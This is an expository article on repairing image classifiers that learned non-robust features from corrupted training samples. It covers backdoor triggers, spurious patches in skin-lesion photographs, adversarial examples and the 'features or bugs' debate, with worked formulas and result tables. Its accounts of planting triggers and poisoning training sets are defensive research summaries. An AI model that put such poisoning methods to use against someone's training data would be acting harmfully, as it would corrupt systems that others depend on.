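# Neural network repair and non-robust features in corrupted training samples

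## What is a corrupted sample, and what does it mean to repair a network?

Neural network repair means changing a trained network so that it stops making a known kind of mistake, without changing the rest of its behaviour. Some of these mistakes come from corrupted samples, which are training examples containing a pattern that does not belong to their class, such as a logo in the corner of a photograph. A network trained on such examples can learn to rely on the logo, and it then makes mistakes when the logo appears on something else or is missing. Researchers have also found faults of this kind in networks for text, audio and malware detection, but most of the evidence comes from image classifiers.

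### How a classifier learns

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. If the input is an image, it reaches the network as a long list of numbers, the brightness values of its pixels, and passes through a series of layers. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, give the standard description. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a further set of numbers called biases, and applies a simple non-linear function $\phi$:

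$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

Here $a_{i-1}$ is the output of the previous layer, and $a_0$ is the image. The last layer gives one probability per class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest probability. Many image networks use convolutional layers, in which a small set of weights, called a filter, slides across the image. SqueezeNet, a fairly small image classifier, has 18 layers and 727,626 adjustable numbers.

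In supervised learning, developers supply training data, meaning inputs with their correct labels, and a loss function that measures how far the network's predictions are from those labels. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the total loss small. The usual method is gradient descent, in which the computer works out which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, changes it slightly in that direction, and repeats the process many thousands of times. The US standards agency NIST (2025) separates this training stage from the deployment stage, when the finished model receives new, unlabelled inputs. Between the two stages, developers measure accuracy on test data, which are labelled examples they kept out of training.

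A feature is any function of the input that the network can use to predict the label. The loss doesn't depend on whether a feature relates to the subject of the picture, so "contains a red square" lowers it as much as "has the shape of a stop sign" if both predict the label equally well. Testing often fails to reveal that a network relies on a stray pattern, because the test data usually come from the same collection as the training data, so the pattern predicts the label there too.

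### Kinds of corrupted sample

Some corruption is deliberate. Gu and colleagues edited photographs of American stop signs, adding a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note to each sign and changing the label to "speed limit". The network they trained on these images classified ordinary signs about as well as one trained on clean data, but it classified most stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. When they stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The square is a trigger, and the behaviour it sets off is a backdoor, also called a neural Trojan. NIST classes the attack as data poisoning, in which an adversary inserts or modifies training samples. An attacker who wants a model to fail on ordinary inputs can instead make small changes to the training images and leave the labels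 correct, which is a form of availability poisoning.

Training images can be corrupted without an attacker, as happened with a set of skin-lesion photographs. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) uses 21,654 images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), of which 19,372 are benign and 2,282 malignant. About half the benign images show a brightly coloured patch on the skin, and none of the malignant ones do. The archive pools pictures from independent groups, and *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) traces the patches to a study of children's moles, in which investigators placed them next to healthy lesions. Every label is correct, but the link between patch and diagnosis is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the data but has nothing to do with cancer. A network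 that relies on it could classify a melanoma as benign because there is a patch beside it.

The third example is an artificial dataset called BlockMNIST, introduced by Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* They built it from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image has one block containing a digit and a "null block" containing a plain square with two diagonals, stacked in random order. The null block carries no information about the label. Yet when the researchers computed the input gradient, which measures how strongly the network's output responds to a small change in each pixel, it highlighted the null block as well as the digit. They call this feature leakage and attribute it to other images in the dataset that have the digit in that position.

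*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same term in a stronger sense, for a classifier that relies partly on the uninformative block. The unrepaired network still classifies 99.17% of BlockMNIST images correctly. The problem shows up in maps of which pixels matter but hardly at all in the network's answers, so BlockMNIST is much weaker evidence of harm than the stop sign example.

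Noise, blur and bad weather corrupt images too. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) describes a digit classifier whose accuracy falls from 96.5% to 20% when fog covers the digits. This failure has a different cause. If the training images contain no fog, the network has not learned to link fog with any label, and the fog obscures the features it does use.

Removing the pattern from a corrupted sample gives a cleansed sample. The two form a clean-corrupted pair, which Yang and colleagues write as $(x, \tilde{x})$, where $\tilde{x}$ is the corrupted sample. An experimenter who planted the trigger already has the clean original. The skin photographs have no clean original, so Yang and colleagues made cleansed versions by hand, covering each patch with skin copied from elsewhere in the same picture. Because this takes so much work, cleansed samples tend to be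 few.

### The repair problem

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRUNE*, set out the repair problem as two objectives. Let $M$ be the trained network, $X_R$ the faulty set of inputs that it gets wrong, $y_r$ the correct label for each input $x_r$ in that set, and $D$ the remaining data, which need no repair. The repaired network $M_R$ should satisfy

$$M_R(x_r) = y_r \quad \text{for every } x_r \in X_R$$

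and should disturb the rest as little as possible. If one simply counts changed labels, the second objective is to minimise

$$\frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \mathbf{1}\left[M_R(x) \neq M(x)\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the repair has changed the network's answer on $x$, and 0 otherwise.

A practical version of the problem limits the repairer to $n$ cleansed samples. Yang and colleagues test their method with $n$ between 1 and 20. A repair that fixed only the listed inputs would be of little use, since the next stop sign with a sticker on it will be a different photograph. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore ask for both generalisation (correct answers on inputs similar to the faulty ones) and locality (unchanged behaviour on dissimilar inputs). To check generalisation, *RepTran* (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) uses one part of the data to train the network, a second to guide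 the repair, and a third, unseen until the end, to measure the result. Its repair sets hold between 14 and 56 misclassified images for each fault.

The skin photographs don't fit this scheme well. A network that relies on the patch correctly classifies a benign lesion with a patch as benign, so those images meet the first objective before any repair. Its errors occur on benign lesions without a patch and on malignant lesions when a patch is added. Yang and colleagues instead try to reduce the difference between the network's outputs on the pair $x$ and $\tilde{x}$, within a fixed limit on lost accuracy (5% on the skin images). The limit is needed because the two outputs could be equal but both wrong.

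### Why not train again from scratch?

Cleaning the training data and retraining the network from scratch may well be the best course when the data are available and the network is small. Sotoudeh and Thakur point out that the data are often unavailable, since the original training set may be private medical information, someone's intellectual property, or lost, and privacy rules oblige some companies to delete data on request. Retraining can also be slow. They put the training time of even SqueezeNet, a small network, at days or weeks. Someone also has to find the corrupted samples first, because retraining on them would probably reproduce the fault.

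Retraining also gives little control over the outcome, since it can change the network in arbitrary ways and introduce new errors. Usman, Gopinath and colleagues (2021), in *NNrepair*, add that the new network may differ so much from the old one that the effort spent on the old one is wasted. Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025), writing from industry in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, report that retraining does not always correct the defect that prompted it. Ishimoto and colleagues treat retraining and repair as complementary, with retraining used to improve general performance when time and data allow, and repair used to fix a specific fault when they do not.

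### Measuring the fault

Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs that do not contain the corrupting pattern. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of inputs with the trigger that receive the attacker's chosen label. It is meaningful only for inputs whose true class differs from that label. With the yellow square as the trigger, Gu and colleagues' network had an ASR of 90.3% and an average clean accuracy of 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. A buyer who tested the network on ordinary photographs would have seen only the 89.3% clean accuracy.

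The usual measure for spurious correlations is the accuracy gap, which is accuracy on inputs with the pattern minus accuracy on inputs without it. The invented figures below, for two networks classifying the same 1,000 skin photographs, show why the gap needs to be reported separately.

| Group | Images | Network A correct | Network B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, with patch | 450 | 405 (90%) | 450 (100%) |
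| Benign, no patch | 450 | 405 (90%) | 378 (84%) |
| Malignant, no patch | 100 | 90 (90%) | 72 (72%) |
| **Whole test set** | **1,000** | **900 (90%)** | **900 (90%)** |
| Malignant, patch pasted in (not in the test set) | 100 | 90 (90%) | 20 (20%) |

Both networks score 90% overall, but B's clean accuracy is 82% (450 of 550), and its gap among benign lesions is 16 points, compared with zero for A. B's worst results are in the bottom row, a group that the original collection does not contain, so no way of dividing the test set would reveal them. Testing for them requires making those images. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior* describes such a test, in which the experimenters blended coloured patches into photographs of melanomas.

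Real figures can be similar to the invented ones. Yang and colleagues' unrepaired skin-lesion network scored 79.0% overall, 87.5% on images with patches and 61.5% on images without them.

The patch probably does not account for all 26 points of that gap. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) suggests that the benign images with patches may be easier to classify even without the patch, perhaps because they show the lesion at a smaller scale. Results from Rieger and colleagues also suggest that these images are easier. They trained a network without any of the patch images, so it had no patches to learn from in that training. Its AUC, the probability that it rates a random malignant image as more suspicious than a random benign one, was 0.88 on test images without patches and rose to 0.93 when the test set included images with them. Comparing each photograph with its own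 cleansed version avoids most of this problem, provided the cleansing leaves no marks of its own.

Overall accuracy can also mislead after a repair, because new errors may cancel out the corrections. Repair researchers therefore measure the repair rate (the share of faulty inputs corrected) separately from the break rate (the share of previously correct inputs that now go wrong). In one of Nakagawa and colleagues' experiments, on photographs of partly hidden cars, overall accuracy held up even though the network got some inputs wrong that it had previously got right.

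### Families of repair, and what they depend on

Most methods for repairing a network trained on corrupted samples fall into three families, though classifications vary. Erasing, or machine unlearning, tries to bring the network to the state it would have reached without the corrupted samples in its training set. Further training, or fine-tuning, continues gradient descent from the existing weights on a small set of clean or cleansed samples. Editing computes a change to the weights of a chosen layer so that the internal signal produced by the corrupting pattern leads to the response the network gives when the pattern is absent.

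Adding or removing the patch changes the network's answer because the network depends on that feature. Any repair also depends on the samples that display the feature, since they are the repairer's only evidence of the fault. *An Empirical Study of Sample Selection Strategies for Large Language Model Repair* (2025) describes the construction of the repair dataset as crucial to success for language models. If a repairer of a sign classifier has only one photograph of a yellow square at the bottom of a sign, the repaired network may ignore yellow squares in general or only squares in that spot. A test that reuses the same square in the same place cannot distinguish between these outcomes.

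## What is a non-robust feature?

In the road-sign experiment, a yellow square predicted "speed limit" in the training data but had nothing to do with what any real sign means. Repair researchers call such a pattern a non-robust feature. The term is better known from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make the network misclassify them. In that work, the term has a narrower meaning that is a poor fit for a yellow square the size of a Post-it note. Much of the evidence that networks rely on non-robust features concerns only the narrower kind.

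### The definitions

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave the narrower definition. They state it for a classifier with two classes, whose label $y$ is either $-1$ or $+1$. A feature $f$ turns an input $x$ into one number, such as how furry the animal in a picture looks. They shift and scale each feature so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1, which puts all features on the same scale. A feature is $\rho$-useful if

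$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\right] \ge \rho$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution from which the images and their labels come, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that distribution, and $\rho$ is a number greater than zero. The product $y \cdot f(x)$ is positive when the sign of the feature matches the label, so a useful feature is one that matches the label on average. A feature is $\gamma$-robustly useful if it still does so after the worst change that an attacker may make:

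$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\, f(x+\delta)\Bigr] \ge \gamma$$

The perturbation $\delta$ consists of small amounts added to the pixel values, and $\Delta(x)$ is the set of perturbations allowed for the image $x$. The symbol $\inf$ means the lowest value that any allowed perturbation can produce. A useful, non-robust feature has a $\rho$ clearly above zero but is not $\gamma$-robustly useful for any $\gamma$ of zero or more. An attacker can therefore make it point, on average, to the wrong class.

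Whether a feature is robust depends on how large a perturbation is allowed. Researchers usually limit either the $L_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, or the $L_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any single value. Most of these experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. An $L_2$ limit of 0.5 lets an attacker change every number by about 0.009, a little over two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. An $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255 lets an attacker change every number by eight steps, which gives an $L_2$ norm of about 1.7.

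Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, worked out the definition for the simplest features, which are weighted sums of the pixel values. For these, the average under attack is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\right] - \epsilon s$$

where $\epsilon$ is the size limit on the perturbation and $s$ is the feature's sensitivity, meaning how far its value can move for each unit of perturbation. Suppose that $\epsilon$ is 0.5. A feature with a usefulness of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 0.2 keeps 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 under attack, so it is robust. A feature with a usefulness of 0.3 and a sensitivity of 2 drops to 0.3 − 1.0 = −0.7, so it is useful but non-robust. Sensitivity is high when the weights pick out a kind of variation that natural images hardly show, because scaling the feature to a variance of 1 then magnifies tiny changes.

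Goh looked for features of this second sort by studying how to tell trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. None of the basic patterns in the pixel data was both useful and non-robust by itself. Fine-grained patterns were the least robust, but each was a poor predictor. Adding many of them together gave a feature that was useful and still easy to reverse.

### A training set with the non-robust features removed

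Ilyas and colleagues then tested whether the features that real networks learn are of this kind. They began with adversarial training, which searches for the allowed perturbation that most increases the loss on each training image, then adjusts the network's weights to classify the perturbed image correctly. Features that a perturbation can reverse are of little use to a network trained this way.

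They used this robust network to build a "robustified" copy of the CIFAR-10 training set. For each training image $x$, they picked another training image at random and changed its pixels, over 1,000 steps of gradient descent, until the robust network's last internal layer gave nearly the same output for it as for $x$. They gave the altered image the label of $x$. Because they had chosen the starting image without regard to that label, anything left over from it could not help predict the label. As a control, they built a second set the same way, using a normally trained network.

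They trained a new network in the normal way on each set and measured its accuracy on the ordinary test images before and after an attacker perturbed them.

| Training | Unperturbed test images | $L_2$ limit of 0.25 | $L_2$ limit of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, on ordinary images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on ordinary images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Normal, on the robustified set | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
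| Normal, on the control set | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Normal training on the changed data produced a fairly robust network, so the training method is not the only cause of the weakness. The network was still much less robust than an adversarially trained one, partly because robustified images differ from ordinary ones. At the 0.25 limit, it scored 62.49% on new robustified images and about 48% on ordinary test images.

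### Training on images that look mislabelled

In another experiment the team kept the non-robust features and made the robust ones useless or misleading. They took a normally trained network $C$ and a training image $x$, chose a target class $t$, and searched for the slightly altered image that the network would most readily assign to $t$:

$$x_{adv} = \underset{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}{\arg\min}\; L_C(x', t)$$

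$L_C$ is the network's loss, and $\varepsilon$, the limit on how far the image can change, was 0.5 in the $L_2$ norm. The search used 100 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the pixels slightly at each step to lower the loss and pulls the image back whenever the total change exceeds $\varepsilon$. The altered image was then stored with the label $t$. To a person, the resulting training set looks like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels.

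They made two such sets. In one, they drew the target class at random for each image. In the other, the target was always the next class on the list, so every bird was labeled "cat" and every deer "dog". They trained new networks on each set and tested them on ordinary images with correct labels. They did the same with photographs from ImageNet, a much larger collection, sorted into nine broad classes.

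| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy on ImageNet test images (nine classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The networks had learned from perturbations that people cannot see, and what they learned carried over to unperturbed photographs. On CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers collected later, the random-target network scored 55% and the fixed-target network 44%, so the result does not depend on one test set.

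The fixed-target result is the stronger evidence, although its accuracy is lower. With random targets, an image's visible content is initially unrelated to its new label, but the perturbation can add a faint connection. Pushing a picture towards "cat" may make it very slightly more cat-like in ways that a person would recognise if they were stronger, and a new network could learn from that. With fixed targets, the visible content is consistently paired with a wrong label. A network that learned from the shapes would learn to call bird shapes "cat" and would get nearly every ordinary test image wrong. To reach 43.7% accuracy, the network must have learned something that links the label "cat" to real cats, and only the perturbation contains that link.

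Ilyas and colleagues checked this by testing the fixed-target network against labels shifted by one class, which are the labels a shape-based network would give. Its answers matched the shifted labels only 16.2% of the time. They also built a second version of the fixed-target set from an adversarially trained network, whose perturbations carry few non-robust features. A network trained on that version scored 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones, so it had learned the shapes.

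### Features or bugs?

The online journal *Distill* published comments on this work in August 2019, along with the team's replies. Some of the comments contained new experiments.

In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured how much of the random-target result could come from robust features. (This leakage is unrelated to the feature leakage in BlockMNIST.) Goh took ten simple features from a robust linear classifier, trained a new linear classifier on only those features of the perturbed images, and tested it on ordinary CIFAR-10. It scored 23.5% when trained on the random-target set and 6.81% when trained on the fixed-target set. The 23.5% is a lower bound, because more complicated robust features could leak too. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%, but Goh compares the 23.5% with the ImageNet total of 88%, so leakage could account for a larger part of the result than the comment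 suggests.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, who also wrote the original paper, accepted the concern in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) and said it was a main reason they made the fixed-target set. Goh agrees that the fixed-target result stands. One of the original paper's controls also suggests leakage. A random-target set built from the adversarially trained network should contain few non-robust features, but a new network trained on it still scored 25.2%.

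Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain nothing a network can usefully learn. Nakkiran trained one network to attack and ten others on the same task, then searched for perturbations that fooled the first network while leaving the other ten correct. In symbols, the search lowered

$$L(f, x, t) + \mathbb{E}_i\left[L(f_i, x, y)\right]$$

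where $f$ is the network under attack, $f_i$ is one of the ten others, $t$ is the target class and $y$ the true one. With an $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255, these perturbations fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time and a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary PGD perturbations fooled the attacked network 99.6% of the time and carried over to a fresh one 52.1% of the time.

Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with the non-transferring perturbations. The new network scored 2.5% on the true labels and 75.9% on the shifted ones, so it had learned the shapes and not the perturbations. In a second demonstration, Nakkiran used images that were almost all black or almost all white, with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier can separate these images perfectly even when an attacker can change each pixel by 0.9 on Nakkiran's scale.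 A network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels failed on nearly all test images after a change of 0.01. The data contained no fragile pattern for it to learn, so the weakness came from overfitting.

The original team replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features. Because some do, they argue, removing the "bugs" from networks will not remove the problem. They added that Nakkiran's result fits a pattern they had already found. When they trained five kinds of network on the fixed-target set, the kinds that learned most from it were also the ones that the original perturbations fooled most often. If that pattern holds, other networks should learn nothing from perturbations that fool none of them.

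Another part of the reply is weaker. The team cited their shifted-label test as evidence that networks rely on the perturbation more than the shape. Nakkiran's own run with ordinary PGD supports this under an $L_2$ limit (33.2% on true labels, 27.3% on shifted ones) but not under an $L_\infty$ limit (23.7% and 40.4%). Which of the two a network relies on more seems to depend on how the perturbations are made. Nakkiran also observed that the experiment amounts to a method for poisoning a training set.

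One of two objections to the definition comes from Nakkiran, who calls it "vacuous" because it lets $f$ be any function. From any robust feature, one can define another that has the same value on every natural image but a different value on the perturbed images around that image. The new feature meets the definition of non-robust, so every dataset has non-robust features.

Goh found a related problem in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*. A feature can count as useful and non-robust even when all of its information comes from a robust feature. For example, the robust feature from the earlier example, with a usefulness of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 0.2, can be mixed equally with a useless feature of sensitivity 2. If the two vary independently and use different pixels, the mixture has a usefulness of about 0.35, which falls to about −0.36 under attack.

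The team conceded that their framework allows such mixtures and that a precise definition is still missing. They answered that mixtures could not explain the result of the fixed-target experiment. An attack on a mixture would reverse only the useless part and leave the robust part tied to the wrong label, so the new network would fail on ordinary images. The experiment therefore supports the existence of non-robust features better than the formula defines them.

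### What do these features respond to?

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, propose that many non-robust features, which people often describe as noise or accidents of a dataset, respond to small pieces of meaningful patterns, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose. They trained networks on fixed-target sets like those of Ilyas and colleagues, then tested them on robustified images, in which only robust features should predict the label. If non-robust features had no connection with meaningful patterns, these networks should score below chance.

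They scored between 21.8% and 25.4% on ImageNet photographs with nine classes, about twice the 11.1% expected from guessing. The score on CIFAR-10 was only 11% to 14% for most versions of the test set, barely above the 10% expected from guessing, so that evidence is weak. Later work found that the robustified images may also contain some non-robust features, which would raise the scores.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features are useful for anything except supervised classification. They built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 with the procedure described above, then trained networks on them by supervised learning and by three methods that use no labels. In contrastive learning, the network learns to recognise two altered copies of an image as the same. In masked image modelling, it fills in missing parts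 of an image, and in diffusion, it removes added noise. They then fitted a simple classifier to each network's internal outputs and compared its accuracy with that achieved by the same method on the original images.

With robust features, the worst of the four methods kept 79.1% of the accuracy it had with the original images. With non-robust features, the worst kept 30.7%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder collection with 200 classes, these figures fell to 67.2% and 13.4%. Adversarial examples also transferred well between different kinds of supervised network but poorly between training methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. They compare these features to backdoor patterns, which also lead to a chosen label without carrying any meaning.

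Their result limits the original claim without refuting it. Ilyas and colleagues defined usefulness as correlation with a label, and by that measure the features are useful. Li and colleagues apply a stricter standard, under which a feature should help in every method of learning. Their finding offers little reassurance to someone repairing a supervised classifier, because the classifier may still be using a shortcut that works only in supervised learning.

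### Two kinds of adversarial example

By 2026 both sides of the "features or bugs" dispute had evidence that their kind of adversarial example exists. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) set out to distinguish the two kinds. They also repeated the relabelling experiments on CIFAR-10 and obtained 62.0% for random targets and 33.4% for fixed ones, compared with the 46.8% and 21.9% that Springer and colleagues had obtained. The fixed-target effect clearly varies in size with the details of training, but every team has found it.

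Their measure relies on the observation that copies of a network trained from different random starting weights tend to learn the same features. For each network under attack they trained four further copies and averaged their outputs, written $\tilde{f}$. They then calculated

$$J = \frac{d\left(\tilde{f}(x),\, \tilde{f}(x+\delta)\right)}{c}$$

where $d$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and $c$ is the average distance between unaltered images of the two classes concerned. If $J$ is near 1, the perturbation has changed the image as much for the other copies as swapping it for a real member of the target class would, so it has altered features that all the copies use. If $J$ is near 0, only the attacked network has changed its answer. The paper calls an example of this sort an adversarial bug.

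Small attacks rely heavily on bugs. With an $L_\infty$ limit of 1/255, 51.4% of the successful attacks on a normally trained CIFAR-10 network had a $J$ below 0.05, compared with 0.1% at 8/255. Bugs are also fragile. When Crawford and colleagues applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes they had used in training, 95.1% of ordinary adversarial examples kept the attacker's label. Of the examples they had built with Nakkiran's method to prevent transfer, 3.9% kept it and 85.7% went back to the correct class.

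The two kinds also respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. It cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 51.4% to 9.2%. It did not change the average perturbation needed to alter the features that the copies share, which was 0.38 in the $L_2$ norm with or without the method, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network. The measure assumes that the copies learn similar features, which may not hold for some networks and datasets, according to the paper.

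Crawford and colleagues also revisited the robustified training set. Under attacks with an $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255, a network trained on it normally kept 2.0% accuracy, while an adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. At 3/255, the figures were 42.2% and 83.2%. These results do not contradict the earlier table, because an attack of 8/255 can be more than three times as large as the strongest one in the original experiment. They do show how quickly the protection falls as attacks get larger.

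The gap does not seem to result from the robustified set protecting against fragile features but not bugs. At 8/255, only 6.4% of the successful attacks on this network had a $J$ below 0.05, so most of them worked by altering shared features. When the researchers built a new "robust" set from this network, the images looked much like those in the non-robust set, so the network had apparently learned non-robust features again from data made to exclude them.

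Their explanation is that a robust feature can be made up of many non-robust parts, and a normally trained network can use those parts. If they are right, the content of the training images does not fully determine which features a network will use. This is a reason not to expect too much from data cleaning, at least for faint features like these, which are harder to remove completely than a logo.

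### The wider sense in repair research

Yang and colleagues describe the faults they repair as unreliable behaviour on "non-robust features of corrupted samples". They count triggers, spurious patterns such as the coloured patches beside moles, and the null block in BlockMNIST among these features, and they leave adversarial attacks out of their study. In their sense, a non-robust feature is whatever cue cleansing removes from the corrupted sample $\tilde{x}$ to produce the cleansed version $x$. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) also applies the term "non-robust" to spurious attributes.

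In the notation used above, the wider sense comes to roughly this:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\right] \ge \rho \quad\text{but}\quad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}'}\left[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\right] \approx 0 \text{ or less}$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data and $\mathcal{D}'$ is the data that the network meets after deployment. No attacker has to perturb anything at that stage, because the link fails when the data change. The null block fits even this formula badly. It appears in every BlockMNIST image, so it is not useful in the training data either.

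Defining the feature through a clean-corrupted pair also gives whoever makes the pair a lot of control over what the feature is. In the skin photographs, the two images in a pair differ in the patch and in any visible edges that the cleansing left behind, and nothing in the pair shows which difference the repairer meant.

A visible pattern can be non-robust in the wider sense but robust in the narrower one. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) planted triggers in CIFAR-10 training images and trained networks adversarially on them. Adversarial training discourages a network from using anything that an allowed perturbation can reverse, so a trigger that still works afterwards has withstood perturbations of that size.

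One trigger was a three-by-three-pixel checkerboard. Its attack success rate was still 100% with an $L_\infty$ limit of 12/255, which makes sense because twelve steps of brightness cannot hide a pattern of strongly contrasting squares. The rate did not fall close to zero until the limit reached 16/255, and by then clean accuracy was down to about 70%. For another trigger, a cartoon picture blended over the whole image, the success rate fell from 98.47% to 4.56% at a limit of just 4/255.

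Image backgrounds behave like the checkerboard. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, tested twenty adversarially trained networks on five benchmarks and found that they relied on backgrounds more than normally trained networks did. A simple linear model may explain why. If a network uses only core features, the ones that carry the label's meaning, an attacker can direct the whole perturbation at them. If the network also uses the background, an attacker with an $L_2$ limit has to divide the perturbation between the two. Under an $L_\infty$ limit, the attacker can change every feature by the full limit at once, so the background helps only when its signal is larger than that of the core features.

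Moayeri and colleagues conclude that training against small perturbations can make a network more dependent on spurious patterns. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* reports cases with smaller perturbations where this does not happen. A network that passes a test against small perturbations may still fail when the background changes.

The table gives an example of each combination. The yellow square and the skin patch are both large and conspicuous, so their placement is inferred from the checkerboard result.

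| | Still predicts the label after deployment | Stops predicting the label when the pattern is removed or the data come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Survives small perturbations** | The shape of a stop sign | A yellow square on a sign, a coloured patch beside a mole, an image background |
| **Small perturbations can reverse it** | The faint patterns that networks learned from the relabelled CIFAR-10 images | A faint picture blended over the whole image as a trigger |

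From here on, "non-robust feature" has the wider sense and covers everything in the table except the shape of the stop sign. "Adversarially non-robust feature" means the kind that Ilyas and colleagues defined, shown in the bottom row. Most repair methods deal with the right-hand column, where the repairer can get a cleansed sample by removing the pattern from an image. The repairer can't do this with the faint patterns at the bottom left, because they occur in ordinary photographs, they help the network classify those photographs correctly, and nobody can see them well enough to cut them out.

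## Why does a network learn such a feature when a sounder one is available?

Every skin photograph with a coloured patch also showed the lesion, so a network could have learned to judge the lesion alone. The loss does not favour core features over others, so the path gradient descent takes largely determines which feature the network relies on.

### A worked example with two features

Suppose each training input consists of two numbers and has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$. The first number is the core feature, $c = y$. The second is $s = 3y$, a shortcut, which is the usual name for a non-robust feature that is easy to use. Both features predict every training label perfectly, but the shortcut varies over a wider range, as a bright patch does compared with a faint skin texture.

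Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a score:

$$f = w_c\,c + w_s\,s$$

The sign of $f$ is the answer, and $1/(1+e^{-f})$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the label $+1$. The margin $m = y f$ is positive when the answer is right and grows with confidence. Here it equals $w_c + 3w_s$ for every example. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and gradient descent moves the weights in the direction

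$$-\nabla L = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}\,(1,\,3)$$

The fraction sets the size of the step and the pair $(1, 3)$ sets its direction. The shortcut's weight therefore grows three times as fast as the core feature's, and if both start at zero, it stays three times as large. When the margin reaches 5, the weights are $(0.5, 1.5)$. The core feature contributes 0.5 to the score and the shortcut contributes $1.5 \times 3 = 4.5$, or 90% of the total. The shortcut contributes nine times as much because its weight and its value are both three times as large.

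| Input with true label +1 | From the core feature | From the shortcut | Score | Probability of the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut as in training | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5 | 0.993 |
| Shortcut absent ($s = 0$) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Shortcut reversed ($s = -3$) | 0.5 | −4.5 | −4 | 0.02 |

Removing the shortcut lowers the classifier's confidence but not its accuracy, since a score of 0.5 still gives the right answer. In a real image, noise could easily outweigh a score that small. Reversing the shortcut makes the answer wrong even without noise.

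Weights of $(5, 0)$, which use only the core feature, would also give a margin of 5 on every example and the same loss. Gradient descent starting from zero doesn't reach them because it takes the steepest route, which here leads to the shortest weight vector that produces a given margin. The vector $(5, 0)$ has a length of 5, while $(0.5, 1.5)$ has a length of about 1.6.

### Simplicity bias

Features in real images differ in more than scale. A network can compute some of them from the pixels almost directly, while others take many steps. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested how much this matters, using data in which they controlled the complexity of each feature. (Three of them later built BlockMNIST.)

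Each input had one simple feature and 49 complex ones, and each feature alone predicted the class perfectly. The simple feature was a number that was positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single cut separated the classes. Each complex feature was a number whose range was divided into five bands that alternated between the classes, so a classifier needed four cuts.

To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values across examples, which breaks its link with the label. Shuffling the simple feature lowered the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling all 49 complex features at once changed neither the networks' predictions nor their confidence, and the result was the same with 249 complex features. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy on them when the researchers removed the simple one.

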